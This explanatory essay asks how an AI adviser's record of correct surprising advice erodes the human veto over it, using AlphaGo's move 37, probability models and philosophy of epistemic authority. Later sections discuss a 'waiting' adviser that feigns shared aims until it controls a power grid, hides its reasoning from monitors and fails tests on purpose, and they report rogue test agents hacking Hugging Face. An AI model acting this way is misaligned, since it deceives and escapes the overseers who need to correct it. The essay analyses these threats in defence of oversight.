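# How a record of surprising right answers weakens the human veto over AI advice

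## What a veto over an AI adviser is and how it can weaken

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A program proposes a diagnosis, a bail decision or a software change, and a doctor, judge or engineer accepts or rejects it. The power to reject is a veto, meant to stop the machine's mistakes, and it works only if people use it when the advice is wrong. Someone who has several times been sure a machine was wrong, and then learned it was right, may stop using the veto. The best-known case of experts mistaking a machine's good decision for an error is a move in a Go game in March 2016.

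### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won the first. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally against an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Players learn from childhood to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, because a higher one concedes too much territory beneath it, but AlphaGo played on the fifth. DeepMind's David Silver recalled in an interview, reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), that some players suspected the operator had put the stone in the wrong place.

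On the English broadcast, commentator Michael Redmond, one of the strongest Western players, said he didn't know whether the move was good or bad, and his partner Chris Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake, according to the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*. Lee took almost 16 minutes to reply.

AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so DeepMind could estimate how likely a human was to play any given move. Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, later studied the program's data. In commentary quoted in *Learning to Play* (2026), he reports that AlphaGo's search had favoured a different continuation a few moves earlier, and that it arrived at move 37 only after Lee's 36th.

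The American Go E-Journal reported Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, as saying that AlphaGo's own estimate favoured a win from the midway point, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Lee resigned after 211 moves. The British Go Association, in *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), put the margin at a few points and quoted Lee as saying that he had never felt he was leading.

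Accounts differ on whether move 37 won the game for AlphaGo. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) calls it decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blamed mistakes that Lee made after his main time ran out. The win can't settle whether the move was good, but there is better evidence from KataGo, a later engine (a program that plays Go or chess and rates moves, now far stronger than any human). KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) inserts one exchange of stones and then picks the same move.

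### Formal and effective vetoes

AlphaGo was a player in Seoul, and nobody had the right to refuse its moves. But suppose Garlock had been playing, with AlphaGo as his *adviser*, an AI system that recommends an answer or action which a person may accept or reject. His belief that move 37 was a mistake would then have been an *objection*, a person's own judgment that a piece of advice is wrong. If he had played a different move, that would have been an *override*, a single use of the veto. Move 37 would have been a *surprising right answer*, advice that the person, or experts in general, judged wrong and that proved correct.

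People can have a formal veto over advice without having an effective one. A *formal veto* is the right or technical power to reject advice, whether or not anyone uses it. An *effective veto* is the share of wrong advice that people actually stop.

A hypothetical laboratory identifies crop diseases from photographs of leaves. A program names the disease, and a botanist signs each report and can replace the program's answer with her own. Growers spray based on the report, and a genetic test settles the question a week later. In her first year the program gives 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and she overrides it 54 times. In 24 of those cases she stops an error, so her effective veto is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. In the other 30 the test proves the program right, and she remembers them. Three years later the program still gets 40 answers in 1,000 wrong, but she overrides it only twice,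 once correctly. Her effective veto is now 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. Her formal veto has not changed, since the override button still works, her contract still gives her the final say, and she still signs every report.

A manager would not discover this by counting overrides, because two overrides would be about the right number if the program had improved until it made one error a year. Only someone who knows which answers were wrong can work out the effective veto.

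The 2.5 per cent is also not proof that she is doing her job badly. In the first year she rejected 60 per cent of the wrong answers and only about 3 per cent of the right ones, which is good *discrimination*, the ability to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Her overrides still reduced the number of correct reports, because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 24 to 1. Even if she named the correct disease every time she caught an error, 954 reports were correct, compared with 960 if she had signed everything.

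What happened to her between the first year and the fourth may be *deference*, which means accepting advice because of who gives it, without being persuaded by the reasons. Other changes of mind come from persuasion. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made a jump at move 40 that nobody had foreseen, and Fan writes in *Challenge Match* that everyone agreed it was right once they had seen it. They were persuaded because they could see what the stone did for the groups around it. A year later, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) described professionals copying AlphaGo's tactics in tournaments, although no one fully understood why the tactics worked and they had not clearly brought consistent wins. That is much closer to deference, even though *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found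 that professional play as a whole improved after AlphaGo.

### How experiments measure reliance

Much of the evidence on *reliance*, meaning how often people switch to an adviser's answer or how far they move toward it, comes from one experimental design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant is the judge and makes the final decision.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, shows the usual order of events in such experiments. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction about them and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and must pick out the features the AI highlighted to show that they have read it. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. In some experiments, the experimenter also tells participants the correct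 answer, which is called *ground-truth feedback*.

For yes-or-no questions, the natural measure is the *switch rate*, the share of initial disagreements with the adviser in which the person's final answer matches the advice. If a participant disagrees with the adviser 40 times and switches to its answer 14 times, the switch rate is 35 per cent. Cases of initial agreement add almost no information. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) tried the procedure on ten students, found that none abandoned an answer the advice confirmed, and so showed advice only when it contradicted the participant. Its participants therefore learned that any advice meant disagreement, a warning that people at work rarely get.

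For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight on advice*:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 160 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 60 units toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

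The average of these weights depends on how it is calculated. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the average weight on a company's AI adviser was 0.38 when averaged within each participant and then across participants. Pooling all the rounds and fitting one weight by least squares gave 0.65. Pooling gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose one person gets advice 10 units away and doesn't move, then gets advice 100 units away and moves 80. The plain average of the two weights is 0.4, while the pooled figure is about 0.79. So the gap between 0.38 and 0.65 probably means that people moved proportionally further when the disagreement was large. That contradicts the older finding, cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), that people discount advice far from their own opinion. The difference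 matters here because surprising advice is often far from what a person first thought.

A surprising right answer counts in an adviser's favour only if people find out that it was right. Without that feedback, they have to judge the adviser by how often it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) models this situation. If a person is right with probability *p* on two-choice questions, an adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For a person who is right 70 per cent of the time, a perfect adviser agrees on only 70 per cent of questions. Someone who just counts agreements can never learn that the adviser is more accurate than they are. People can learn this if they give more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure of, since those are the most likely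 to be right. But an adviser that contradicts a confident answer then loses trust, even when it is correct. An adviser's *track record* therefore means the past advice whose correctness the person has been able to learn.

Even when people get feedback on advice, an adviser's credit tends to build slowly. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises earlier advice research as finding that an adviser gains reputation over many good answers and loses it after a couple of bad ones. A few surprising successes might still build more trust than this pattern suggests, because people may be especially impressed by a model that proves correct where they were confidently wrong. The experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tests this idea. Participants answer 30 hard two-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The researchers then draw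 on each participant's most confident answers when they choose where the model will disagree.

### Two ways to lose an effective veto

The botanist's decline from 60 per cent to 2.5 per cent could have happened in two ways, and the laboratory's log would look the same in both. She may still see that the program is wrong but sign anyway because it has so often turned out to be right. Or she may have stopped looking at the photographs, in which case she has no objection to set aside.

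The two ways a veto can weaken can be measured separately. Let *d* be the share of wrong advice to which the person objects, and *s* the share of those objections that the person then drops. The effective veto is *d* × (1 − *s*). In her first year the botanist objected to 32 of the 40 wrong answers and dropped 8 of the objections, so *d* was 0.8, *s* was 0.25, and the product was 0.6. If the record has made her less willing to act on her objections, *d* is still 0.8 in the fourth year, but she drops 31 of her 32 objections. If she has instead stopped checking the advice, she notices a single wrong answer and overrides it, so *d* has fallen to 0.025 and *s* is zero. Asking her what she would have written on her own would distinguish the cases, because she could name a different disease in the first but would have no answer in the second.

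During the Seoul match, Fan doubted one of AlphaGo's moves and then dropped his objection. AlphaGo had won the first three games. In the fourth, some of its moves looked strange and could have passed for part of a plan, but Hassabis confirmed that they were mistakes, IBTimes India reported, and Lee won. In the fifth, AlphaGo exchanged a pair of stones at move 58 and a whole group of its own died. Fan wondered whether this was another critical blunder. He then checked the program's data, found that its estimated chance of winning had barely moved, and concluded that AlphaGo was not confused this time and was by no means behind. He may well have been right, since AlphaGo went on to win, and his reasons also included the rest of the board. But the estimate came from the same program whose move he doubted, and that program had estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent when it made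 its losing mistake at move 79 of the fourth game.

The judge-advisor design works well for studying objections that people drop, but poorly for those that never form. Participants must give a first answer before they see any advice, so they all look at the question. This keeps *d* higher than it might be in an office where the program's answer is already on the screen when the person sits down. A laboratory switch rate therefore mostly measures *s*. Evidence about people who have stopped looking has to come largely from settings where they don't have to answer first.

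### Three views of the change

People who study or design such arrangements disagree about how to judge a veto that is no longer used. Some think deferring to the adviser is rational, because a person who has learned that it is usually right when the two disagree has good reason to distrust their own objection. Others think people must keep the veto and be ready to use it whatever the record, because past successes cannot guarantee that the next piece of advice is safe. A third group thinks overruling machines too often is still the more common mistake, and cites *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to rely on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it err.

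## The case for giving way to a better adviser

The botanist who signs almost everything in her fourth year may have learned from experience. On the view that giving way is rational, each of her objections was evidence about the leaf in the photograph, and the genetic tests have shown her how much that evidence is worth when the program's answer contradicts it. The argument can be stated with basic probability, which also makes its assumptions clear.

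### Who is right when the two disagree

Take a question with two possible answers. The person is right with probability *h* and the adviser with probability *a*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They disagree when the adviser is right and the person wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *h*), or when the person is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability *h*(1 − *a*). Given a disagreement, then,

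P(adviser right) = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

If a person is right 80 per cent of the time and an adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, they disagree on 230 out of 1,000 questions. The adviser is right on 190 of those, or 83 per cent.

The person could reply that this treats all her objections alike, although she is surer of some than of others and overrides only when she is nearly certain. The formula can account for this if *h* and *a* both refer to the kind of question at hand. Suppose she is right 97 per cent of the time on a certain kind of question and the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time. The adviser's chance of being right in a dispute is then only 0.37, so she should override. If its accuracy on these questions rises to 99 per cent, the chance is 0.75. Three in four of her near-certain objections are then mistaken, even though she is as careful as before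 and feels just as sure.

This is hard to accept because the 97 per cent describes all her confident answers, and the adviser agrees with most of them. They disagree only in the rare cases where one of them is wrong, and that is more often the one who makes more errors overall. An adviser that improves from 95 to 99 per cent accuracy makes four fifths fewer errors, although the gain looks small.

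### Learning from disputes alone

Few people know their own accuracy on a given kind of question, let alone the adviser's, but they need neither number if they count who wins their disputes. Let *p* be the chance that the adviser is right in a dispute, and suppose a person starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The adviser then wins ten disputes in a row. The probability of that is *p*¹⁰, so the person should now weight each value of *p* by *p*¹⁰. The weighted average of *p* is the integral of *p*¹¹ divided by the integral of *p*¹⁰, both taken from 0 to 1, which is (1/12)/(1/11), or 11/12. In general, after *w* wins and *l* losses for the adviser, the estimated chance that the adviser wins the next dispute is (*w* + 1)/(*w* + *l* + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace.

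So ten straight wins by the adviser are enough to take someone from complete ignorance to 92 per cent confidence in it. Initial distrust slows this down. Someone who began as though she had already seen the adviser lose nine disputes and win one would reach only 12/22, or about 55 per cent, after the same ten wins.

The count must also include the overrides that were right. The botanist's 54 first-year overrides, 30 of them mistaken, give an estimate of 31/56, or 55 per cent, which is a weak reason to defer. If she remembers only the 30 mistakes, the same formula gives 31/32, or 97 per cent, which is badly wrong even though she reasoned correctly from what she remembered.

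### When an override still pays

An override can make sense even when it is probably wrong, because one mistake may cost more than the other. Suppose the program classifies a leaf as healthy, but the botanist thinks she sees early blight. Spraying a healthy field costs the grower $500, while leaving a blighted field unsprayed costs $20,000. Even if the program was right in all ten of their earlier disputes of this kind, she should override it, because following it has a 1/12 chance of losing $20,000, or about $1,667 on average, while overriding it has an 11/12 chance of losing $500, or about $458 on average.

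If the adviser is right with probability *p*, the expected loss from following it is (1 − *p*) times the loss from wrongly following, and the expected loss from overriding it is *p* times the loss from wrongly overriding. Overriding is therefore better when the loss from wrongly following is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the loss from wrongly overriding. After ten straight wins this threshold is 11, and in the blight case the ratio of losses is 40.

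The threshold can be computed from the record as (*w* + 1)/(*l* + 1). It reaches 40 after 39 straight wins, and beyond that point the botanist should sign even the report on the suspected blight. A single loss after the first ten wins would halve it, from 11 to 5.5. On this argument, humans should keep the veto but save it for cases in which one mistake is much worse than the other, and the difference must be larger with every dispute the adviser wins.

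### Errors that the person and the adviser share

Independence rarely holds exactly. A blurred photograph can mislead both the botanist and the program, and a program that learned from botanists' labels may have learned their mistakes too. Let *c* be the share of questions on which both are wrong. The adviser alone is right on a share 1 − *h* − *c* of the questions, and the person alone on a share 1 − *a* − *c*, so the adviser's chance of being right in a dispute becomes

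P(adviser right) = (1 − *h* − *c*) / [(1 − *h* − *c*) + (1 − *a* − *c*)]

Suppose the human is right 80 per cent of the time and the adviser 95 per cent. If their errors are independent, *c*, the share of questions both get wrong, is 0.01. If *c* is 0.04 instead, the adviser is right in 160 of the 170 disputes in every 1,000 questions, or 94 per cent. If the two never err together, it is right in 80 per cent. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for giving way when the adviser is more accurate. The more accurate party is right in most disputes whatever the value of *c*, because the formula subtracts *c* from both error rates.

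When the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the answers they agree on become less reliable. If their errors are independent, 10 of the 770 answers they agree on are wrong, or 1.3 per cent. With *c* at 0.04, 40 of 830 are wrong, or 4.8 per cent. The person's veto can't stop these errors because she makes them too, and they never enter her record of disputes.

Errors can also be linked across disputes. If all ten of the adviser's wins concerned one fungus that the botanist had learned to identify wrongly, they would count for little more than one win. A crowd of objectors can likewise share an error. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, imagines an expert at mental arithmetic who is right 90 per cent of the time and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If the laypeople calculate independently and all reach the same answer,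 they outweigh the expert. If each were right 51 per cent of the time, 55 laypeople in agreement would be enough. But the players who doubted move 37 had all learned the same rule about shoulder hits, so the others' agreement would have added little to the first player's doubt.

### Authority that replaces one's own reasons

Long before anyone needed this argument for machines, Joseph Raz developed a version of it in political philosophy to explain when anyone should obey a state. His "normal justification thesis", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), holds that one person normally has authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's directives than by acting on those reasons directly. Raz thought that a legitimate directive is *pre-emptive*, in that it gives the subject both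 a reason to act and a reason not to act on his own assessment of the matter. Its scope may be limited. For example, a manager's instruction can pre-empt an employee's view that another method would be more efficient, but not the objection that the work is dangerous.

Raz goes this far because of an argument about track records, which Jennifer Lackey (2018) quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before attacking it. Suppose that I am wrong more often than the authority in some range of cases, and that I make up my own mind first and then give its verdict some extra weight. My error rate falls to the authority's where the extra weight changes my mind, but stays as high as it was where I hold out, so only complete deference brings me up to the authority's level. In the example of the 1,000 questions, a person who holds out in half the disputes, with no skill at choosing which,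 gets 875 answers right instead of 950.

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) extends this from action to belief. She argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my other reasons for and against, rather than be weighed alongside them. She allows that an object such as a GPS system can be an authority in this sense, although she thinks that trust between persons adds something important.

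Lackey also appeals to experiments in which subjects predict whether a green or a red light will flash next, when green flashes 75 per cent of the time. She reports that rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time, while people choose green on about three quarters of the trials. If people can't tell which flashes will be green, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time. Someone who accepts a good adviser's answer only most of the time, in order to stay involved, makes the same mistake.

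Raz's conclusion depends on the person having no other relevant information, so it doesn't follow if the botanist can tell which of her objections are good. Raz's example was a choice between selling shares and keeping them, but Arnon Keren objected that someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment, which at least avoids believing something false. Zagzebski answers that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that the person does best to withhold whenever it does. That seems right for an adviser that recognises its hard cases, but less convincing for one that answers everything with the same assurance. A person who suspends judgment can often check the answer. If wrongly deferring and wrongly refusing to defer are equally bad, and the adviser has won ten disputes out of ten, a check that settles the question is worthwhile whenever it is less than a twelfth as burdensome as a mistake.

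### Deferring to an expert without switching off

Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) gives a less drastic account. In his technical sense, I treat someone as an *expert* when I adopt their probability as my own. If the weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, so do I. But suppose I have been secretly seeding the clouds and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, says 5 per cent. I should then adopt the probability she would have if she knew what I know. Elga calls this treating her as a *guru*.

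Elga thinks that complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, Elga would conclude that she was crazy. For ordinary, imperfect advisers, he proposes that when an adviser disagrees with me, my confidence that I am right should equal the confidence I would have had, before thinking the question through, that I would be right in a disagreement of this sort. The disagreement formula calculates this confidence.

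The rule forbids me to use my reasoning about the disputed question to decide who is the better judge of it. Elga argues for this with the case of two friends who watch a long series of horse races, start out equally good at judging the winner, and never learn the official results. If one of them were entitled to be 70 per cent confident that she was right in each dispute, she would end up almost certain that she was the better judge merely because her friend kept disagreeing with her, which is absurd. A botanist who never saw the genetic tests and scored every dispute by her own opinion would make the same mistake, and would keep overriding the program with growing confidence.

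Elga's rule still lets a person dismiss a ridiculous answer. He borrows an example in which two friends of equal ability divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The one who got $28 can trust her own answer, because she would have expected in advance that if her friend's answer looked insane to her, the friend would be the one who was wrong. Elga then changes the story so that each finds the other's answer insane, and in their many earlier disputes of this kind, each was wrong about half the time. In that case she should think her friend is as likely to be right as she is.

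Surprising right answers weaken a veto more than ordinary successes do. An adviser could be right 95 per cent of the time overall and still be wrong nearly every time its advice looks absurd. Someone who believes this about her adviser can accept its ordinary advice and override the advice that looks absurd without contradicting herself. Once advice that looked absurd has repeatedly proved correct, she loses her reason for treating apparent absurdity as a sign of error.

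### Outrageous advice

Lackey thinks that pre-emption, as Raz and Zagzebski describe it, leaves a person no way to reject advice that is obviously false. In her example, a churchgoer regards his pastor as a moral authority, and the pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all the churchgoer's other reasons, he must disregard the vast evidence against the claim. Lackey adds that it is hard to see how the claim could strike him as outrageous, since it is outrageous only in light of everything else he knows.

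Zagzebski anticipated something like this with the case of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts her belief that she shouldn't take that many pills more than her judgment that the doctor is an authority, so she can stop treating the doctor as one. Lackey replies that this amounts to following an authority except when there is strong evidence against doing so, which people who simply weigh evidence already do. It also falls short of following the authority "all of the time", which the argument from track records required.

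Lackey then proposes policies that she says would beat complete deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain, or knows, that it is wrong. The exception for knowledge can only help, because nobody can know something false, but a person who is wrongly certain also believes that she knows, so she can't reliably apply it. The exception for certainty helps only if she is right more often when certain than the adviser is on the same questions. If she is right 97 per cent of the time, the exception raises her accuracy when the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time and lowers it when the adviser is right 99 per cent of the time. Whether real people's certainty is that reliable is an empirical question, and in some fields their overrides have made results worse. Lackey is right that a person can have a useful exception even when her adviser is better than she is, but a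 string of right answers that surprised her is evidence that she doesn't have one.

Grundmann, who defends pre-emption, agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply fails. Someone who learns that red lamps are lighting a row of objects can no longer use their red appearance, however vivid, as evidence of their colour or as proof that the lamps are off. Similarly, once an expert's word has cancelled a layperson's reasons, the layperson can't use them to challenge the expert's authority. Grundmann proposes instead that an expert's word cancels only reasons from the expert's field, and only those the expert has probably considered already. A layperson can still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and the opinions of other experts. The patient may reject the 4,000 pills because she would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors ever gave them, and a layperson may reject a forecast of raining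 potatoes because it conflicts with ordinary physics.

Grundmann tests this on eight outrageous statements and finds grounds for rejecting six. He accepts that in an isolated community with one doctor and no outside information, it could be rational to believe the doctor about the pills. He defends this by pointing out that outrageous expert judgments are often true. Under relativity, for example, it is false that any two events are either simultaneous or not. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85 per cent of people don't switch. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann also blames part of the public's distrust of experts on the ideal of using one's own critical thinking without restriction.

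His solution works less well for an adviser that outperforms every human expert. A layperson who rejected advice because most experts disagreed with it would have rejected move 37. Users can still use logic and physics to check the advice of a program that only plays Go, but these checks offer much less protection against a general-purpose system that is also better than its user at both.

### AI systems as authorities

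Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities, because authority depends on superior reliability and not on having beliefs. The case for pre-emption then looks even better than it does with human experts, since some systems working in narrow fields don't tire and give more reproducible answers. But Lange thinks the objections also grow stronger. Users who see an impressive record may assume that the system has already taken their own reasons into account. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their knowledge, whereas a system may give wrong answers in the same manner as right ones. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict also has no reasons left.

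Lange therefore thinks users should treat the system's output as a weighty reason alongside their own. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference if the question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if they have reasons the system plausibly didn't consider. This usually leads to the same action as pre-emption, but users have to keep thinking about the question to notice when one of the exceptions applies.

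The exception for reasons the system didn't consider has the widest support. Elga's cloud-seeder example relies on it, and Grundmann builds it into his definition of what an expert's word can cancel. Suppose the botanist learns that the grower spilled herbicide on the field last week, and the program has seen only the photograph. The program won earlier disputes when both had the same evidence, so those wins are little guide to this case. She can override it without claiming to be better at reading leaves. Disagreement from a second AI system is harder to interpret, and its agreement can add almost no support if both systems learned from the same data and share the same errors.

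All these arguments assume that wrong advice is an honest mistake. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* uses the case of experts who prey on the people who trust them to challenge both the original and the revised versions of pre-emption. An adviser that gave right answers until a wrong one served its purposes would win every dispute up to that point, so the botanist's count of wins and losses would give her no warning.

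## The case for keeping the veto whatever the record

Some people conclude that humans should keep a veto over an AI adviser however often it has been right, because a good record can't rule out a predatory adviser. They also argue that even with a perfectly honest adviser, many decisions have no answer that later proves correct, and some may be for people to make even if they make them badly.

### An adviser that is waiting

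The aims of a program that names crop diseases are not a concern, but those of a general-purpose AI system can be. Suppose an electricity company takes advice from such a system on running its grid. Its engineers have checked 10,000 recommendations and found all of them right, including several they had been sure were wrong. The system now recommends that they let it operate the switches directly. An adviser that shares the company's aims could have produced this record. So could one that has different aims, knows that the engineers would shut it down if it acted on them, and gives good advice until it no longer needs their permission.

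Bayes' rule shows how much the record should change the engineers' minds:

P(waiting | record) / P(shared aims | record) = [P(waiting) / P(shared aims)] × [P(record | waiting) / P(record | shared aims)]

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the record is under each hypothesis. If both kinds of adviser are equally likely to give right answers, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. An engineer who began at 49 to 1 in favour of shared aims is still at 49 to 1 after 10,000 right answers.

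A good record can even make it more likely that an adviser is waiting. Suppose an engineer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the system is poor and right 60 per cent of the time, a 49 per cent chance that it is excellent and shares the company's aims, and a 1 per cent chance that it is excellent and waiting. After 30 straight right answers, she can all but rule out the poor system, which would have had less than one chance in four million of such a run. The chance that the system shares the company's aims rises to about 98 per cent, and the chance that it is waiting doubles to about 2 per cent.

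This matters when the system asks for control of the switches. Laplace's formula treats all recommendations as alike, so it puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 10,002. If a waiting adviser would choose this moment to give a wrong recommendation, the chance is 1 in 50. Engineers who relied on Laplace's estimate would refuse only if wrongly agreeing would do more than 10,001 times as much harm as wrongly refusing. At 1 in 50, they should refuse if it would do more than 49 times as much harm. Permanently losing control of a grid could easily be that much worse than switching a little more slowly.

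The engineers may have no objection to the request, though. An adviser clever enough to wait could also pick a recommendation with no visible fault, and engineers who veto only what looks wrong would approve it. The veto helps here only if it covers a whole kind of action, such as giving up the switches, and the engineers refuse any such action even when the particular recommendation looks fine.

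The best-known account of such an adviser is the *treacherous turn* in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI behaves cooperatively, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it starts to reshape the world according to its own values, without warning. Bostrom, a philosopher, imagines that in the years before this, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, and accidents become rarer, so the public concludes that smarter AIs are safer.

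Then a laboratory tests a much more general system in a sealed environment, and it behaves well. Anyone who still predicts disaster now has very little credibility, because earlier alarmists have been wrong again and again, the trend in the data is against her, and whole industries depend on going ahead. If the botanist should distrust her own objections because of her record, the public should distrust this person too, since she has lost every dispute so far. Bostrom answers that greater intelligence may make a system safer up to some point and more dangerous beyond it. Data from below that point would look the same whether or not the point exists.

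A treacherous turn can happen without pretence. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, so it does. Later it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more fully. Its goal never changed, and it had nothing to hide until it thought of the electrodes.

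Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, objects that this kind of reasoning may prove too much. He compares it with a defence of belief in God. Some atheists argue that suffering which seems pointless, like that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, probably is pointless, and that a good God would not allow it. "Sceptical theists" reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Their critics answer that anyone who believed this would have no idea whether to rescue a dying child, since the child's suffering might serve some greater good. Similarly, if good behaviour is never evidence of good aims, and an AI can also hide how capable it is, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be biding its time. Danaher thinks we could either dismiss this as absurd, a version of Hume's doubt about whether the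 sun will rise tomorrow, or accept it, in which case we should shut down all AI research.

If the likelihood ratio is 1, however, the record doesn't change an engineer's odds between the two capable advisers. Someone who put the chance that Watson was plotting at one in a billion can keep that estimate. For the grid adviser, the odds stay at 49 to 1, and whether those starting odds were reasonable has to be judged on evidence other than its answers.

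### Evidence about aims

Developers have other ways to learn about a system's aims. They know what behaviour its training rewarded. Interpretability researchers try to use a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. Testers can give a system chances to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. Suppose a test catches half of all waiting advisers and never flags an adviser that shares its developers' aims. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, so it doubles the odds in favour of shared aims, and five independent passes would raise them from 49:1 to 1,568:1. But an adviser that passes one test because it recognises tests will probably recognise the other four. In that case, five passes provide no more evidence than one, and the odds rise only to 98:1.

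Bostrom foresaw this reply. In passages Danaher quotes, Bostrom suggests that a smart enough AI would realise that its programmers might be monitoring its internal workings, and would adjust its thinking accordingly. It might also fail hard tests on purpose to look weaker than it is. The programmers would have only a brief chance to catch it, after it first thought of deceiving them and before it hid that thought.

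Tests are as uninformative as the record if the concealment is perfect, but that is a strong assumption. Suppose a waiting adviser makes a revealing slip once in every 1,000 answers on average, and that engineers would notice the slip and an adviser with shared aims would never make it. If an adviser gives 5,000 answers without such a slip, the chance that it is waiting falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 7,300. The record therefore proves nothing only if the imitation is almost flawless, which is more plausible for a system far more capable than its overseers than for one roughly their equal.

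Tests can also reveal bad behaviour. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI. Such an attack is far more likely from systems that disregard their developers' wishes than from systems that respect them, however well the agents did on ordinary tasks.

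If engineers had strong enough evidence of this kind about the grid adviser, they could reasonably let it control the switches. The treacherous turn is therefore a reason not to give up the veto because of a good record alone. The AI that aims to make its sponsor happy is a harder case. An examination in its early years would have found nothing wrong, so engineers would have to repeat the examination whenever the system gained a new ability.

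### Decisions that nothing later proves right

The botanist could use the program's record to estimate how likely she was to spray a healthy field or leave a blighted one unsprayed, but not to judge how bad each mistake would be. The $500 and the $20,000 covered only the grower's losses. If the spray also kills bees, someone has to decide how much of the harvest the bees are worth, and a genetic test a week later can't settle that. A program that is right about 960 leaves in 1,000 has no record on this question, so people are making a mistake if they defer to it on the bees because it was right about the blight.

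Researchers who study advice on such questions have no correct answers to compare it with. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Each dilemma set two values against each other, and the researchers assumed that the participant's values favoured the option matching whichever of the two she had scored higher on. Three chatbots then gave advice. One recommended the favoured option for reasons that matched her values, another recommended it for reasons that didn't, and the third reasoned from her values to the other option.

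Participants most often said they would go for advice to the chatbot that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision. They chose it 40 per cent of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the one that agreed with them on both. They seem to have wanted an argument they could take seriously more than confirmation. When offered the same three chatbots for new tasks, they rejected all of them in 12 per cent of choices if the chatbot would only be consulted, and in 38 per cent if it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and reluctance doesn't show that people are right to be reluctant. But participants clearly saw a difference between hearing an adviser's view on a question of values and letting it decide.

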